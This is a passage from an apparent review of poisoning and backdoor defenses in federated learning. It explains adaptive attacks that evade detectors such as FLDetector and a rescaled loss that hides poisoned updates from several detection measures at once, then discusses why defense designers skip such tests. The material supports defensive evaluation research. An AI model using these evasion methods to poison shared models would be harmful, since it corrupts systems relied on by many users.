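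In a longer study, also of 50 defenses, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, built an adaptive attack of their own against a defense called FLDetector. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one and from how the shared model has changed, and flags clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction. The attacker can make the same prediction, so each malicious client sends

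$$\text{update} = \text{predicted update} + P$$

where $P$ points in a harmful direction. The attacker sets its length to the average gap between past predictions and actual updates, so the malicious update is no further from the prediction than usual. In all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious clients that they tried, FLDetector missed some malicious clients. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, it missed all of them. But it had also missed every malicious client on that dataset in an earlier test with an existing attack, so the better evidence for adaptation comes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, where FLDetector had caught every malicious client in the earlier test.

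Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, looked at defenses that detect and remove poisoned updates, and found that designers had tested most of them against adaptive attackers. This differs from what Khan and colleagues found, but the findings are compatible because the two reviews cover different sets of defenses. Krauß and Dmitrienko criticized the tests because each paper defined "adaptive" in its own way, and none let the attacker adapt properly to several detection measures at once.

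The usual method adds a penalty for looking suspicious to the attacker's training objective. If the defense checks several measures, the attacker adds up the penalties, and a very small one gets lost. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's example, the attack's own loss is 10 and the two penalties are 1 and 0.0001. Training then all but ignores the second penalty, and the defense can still catch the attacker on that measure. They fixed this by rescaling each term once at the start:

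$$\alpha\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \cdots)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between a strong attack and a well-hidden one. In the example, $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 100{,}000$ bring both penalties up to 10. The attacker can also replace some of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model. With these changes, Krauß and Dmitrienko got past all nine defenses they tried. They then proposed their own defense, which checks six measures, and report that it withstands the same attacker. They designed and tested this defense themselves, and someone else could still find a better way to adapt the attack.

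The lack of adaptive tests does not mean that deployed systems are easy to poison. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) re-ran representative attacks under more practical conditions and found that idealized experiments often overstate the risk. Khan and colleagues found something similar using Stack Overflow text and about 300,000 clients. Even with no defense, their attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of the clients, or about 6,000 devices, were malicious. A designer can use such results to justify assuming a smaller attacker budget, but still has to test whether an informed attacker can succeed within it.

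### Why designers leave the test out

None of these reviews asked designers why they had not run an adaptive test, so most explanations are inferences.

The first possible reason is a lack of compute. Abad and colleagues used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer on fixed attacks alone, and several defenses did not finish within ten hours. Adaptive attacks on robust-training defenses take even more compute. These demands make broad testing difficult, but they don't show that a lack of compute stopped any particular designer from running an adaptive attack. Some adaptive attacks need little compute, such as Koh and colleagues' fastest attack on the spam filters. Designers in the 183 papers typically compared their method with five or six other defenses, and many could have used some of that compute for an adaptive attack.

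The lack of a standard adaptive attack is a more convincing explanation. A designer can download BadNets and run it in an afternoon, but must work out an adaptive attack for each new defense. Cinà and colleagues write that automating such tests is "not trivial", and Tramèr and colleagues had concluded much the same about test-time attacks. In June 2022, the software library with the most poisoning attacks and defenses included only one adaptive backdoor attack, Tan and Shokri's. The popularity of old attacks in the 183 papers fits this explanation, since researchers tend to use what is available. Abad and colleagues also blame a lack of clear guidelines, which they believe leads researchers to choose attacks that are easy to implement.

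Publishing incentives may also discourage adaptive tests. Abad and colleagues write that pressure to publish quickly often makes experiments less thorough, but they offer no direct evidence. Adaptive tests are more common in papers at security conferences, perhaps because reviewers there ask for them more often. However, the difference amounts to only about six of the 48 security papers, and the two groups of conferences may attract different kinds of work. If reviewers expect near-perfect defenses, as Eykholt and colleagues complain, designers risk rejection if they find a successful adaptive attack, so they have a reason not to search hard for one.

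Some papers, including *FL-WBC* and EPIC, explain the lack of an adaptive test by arguing that adapting an attack to their defense would be impossible or too difficult. Each argument identifies the step an attacker would have to get past, which is also where the designers could have started building an adaptive attack.
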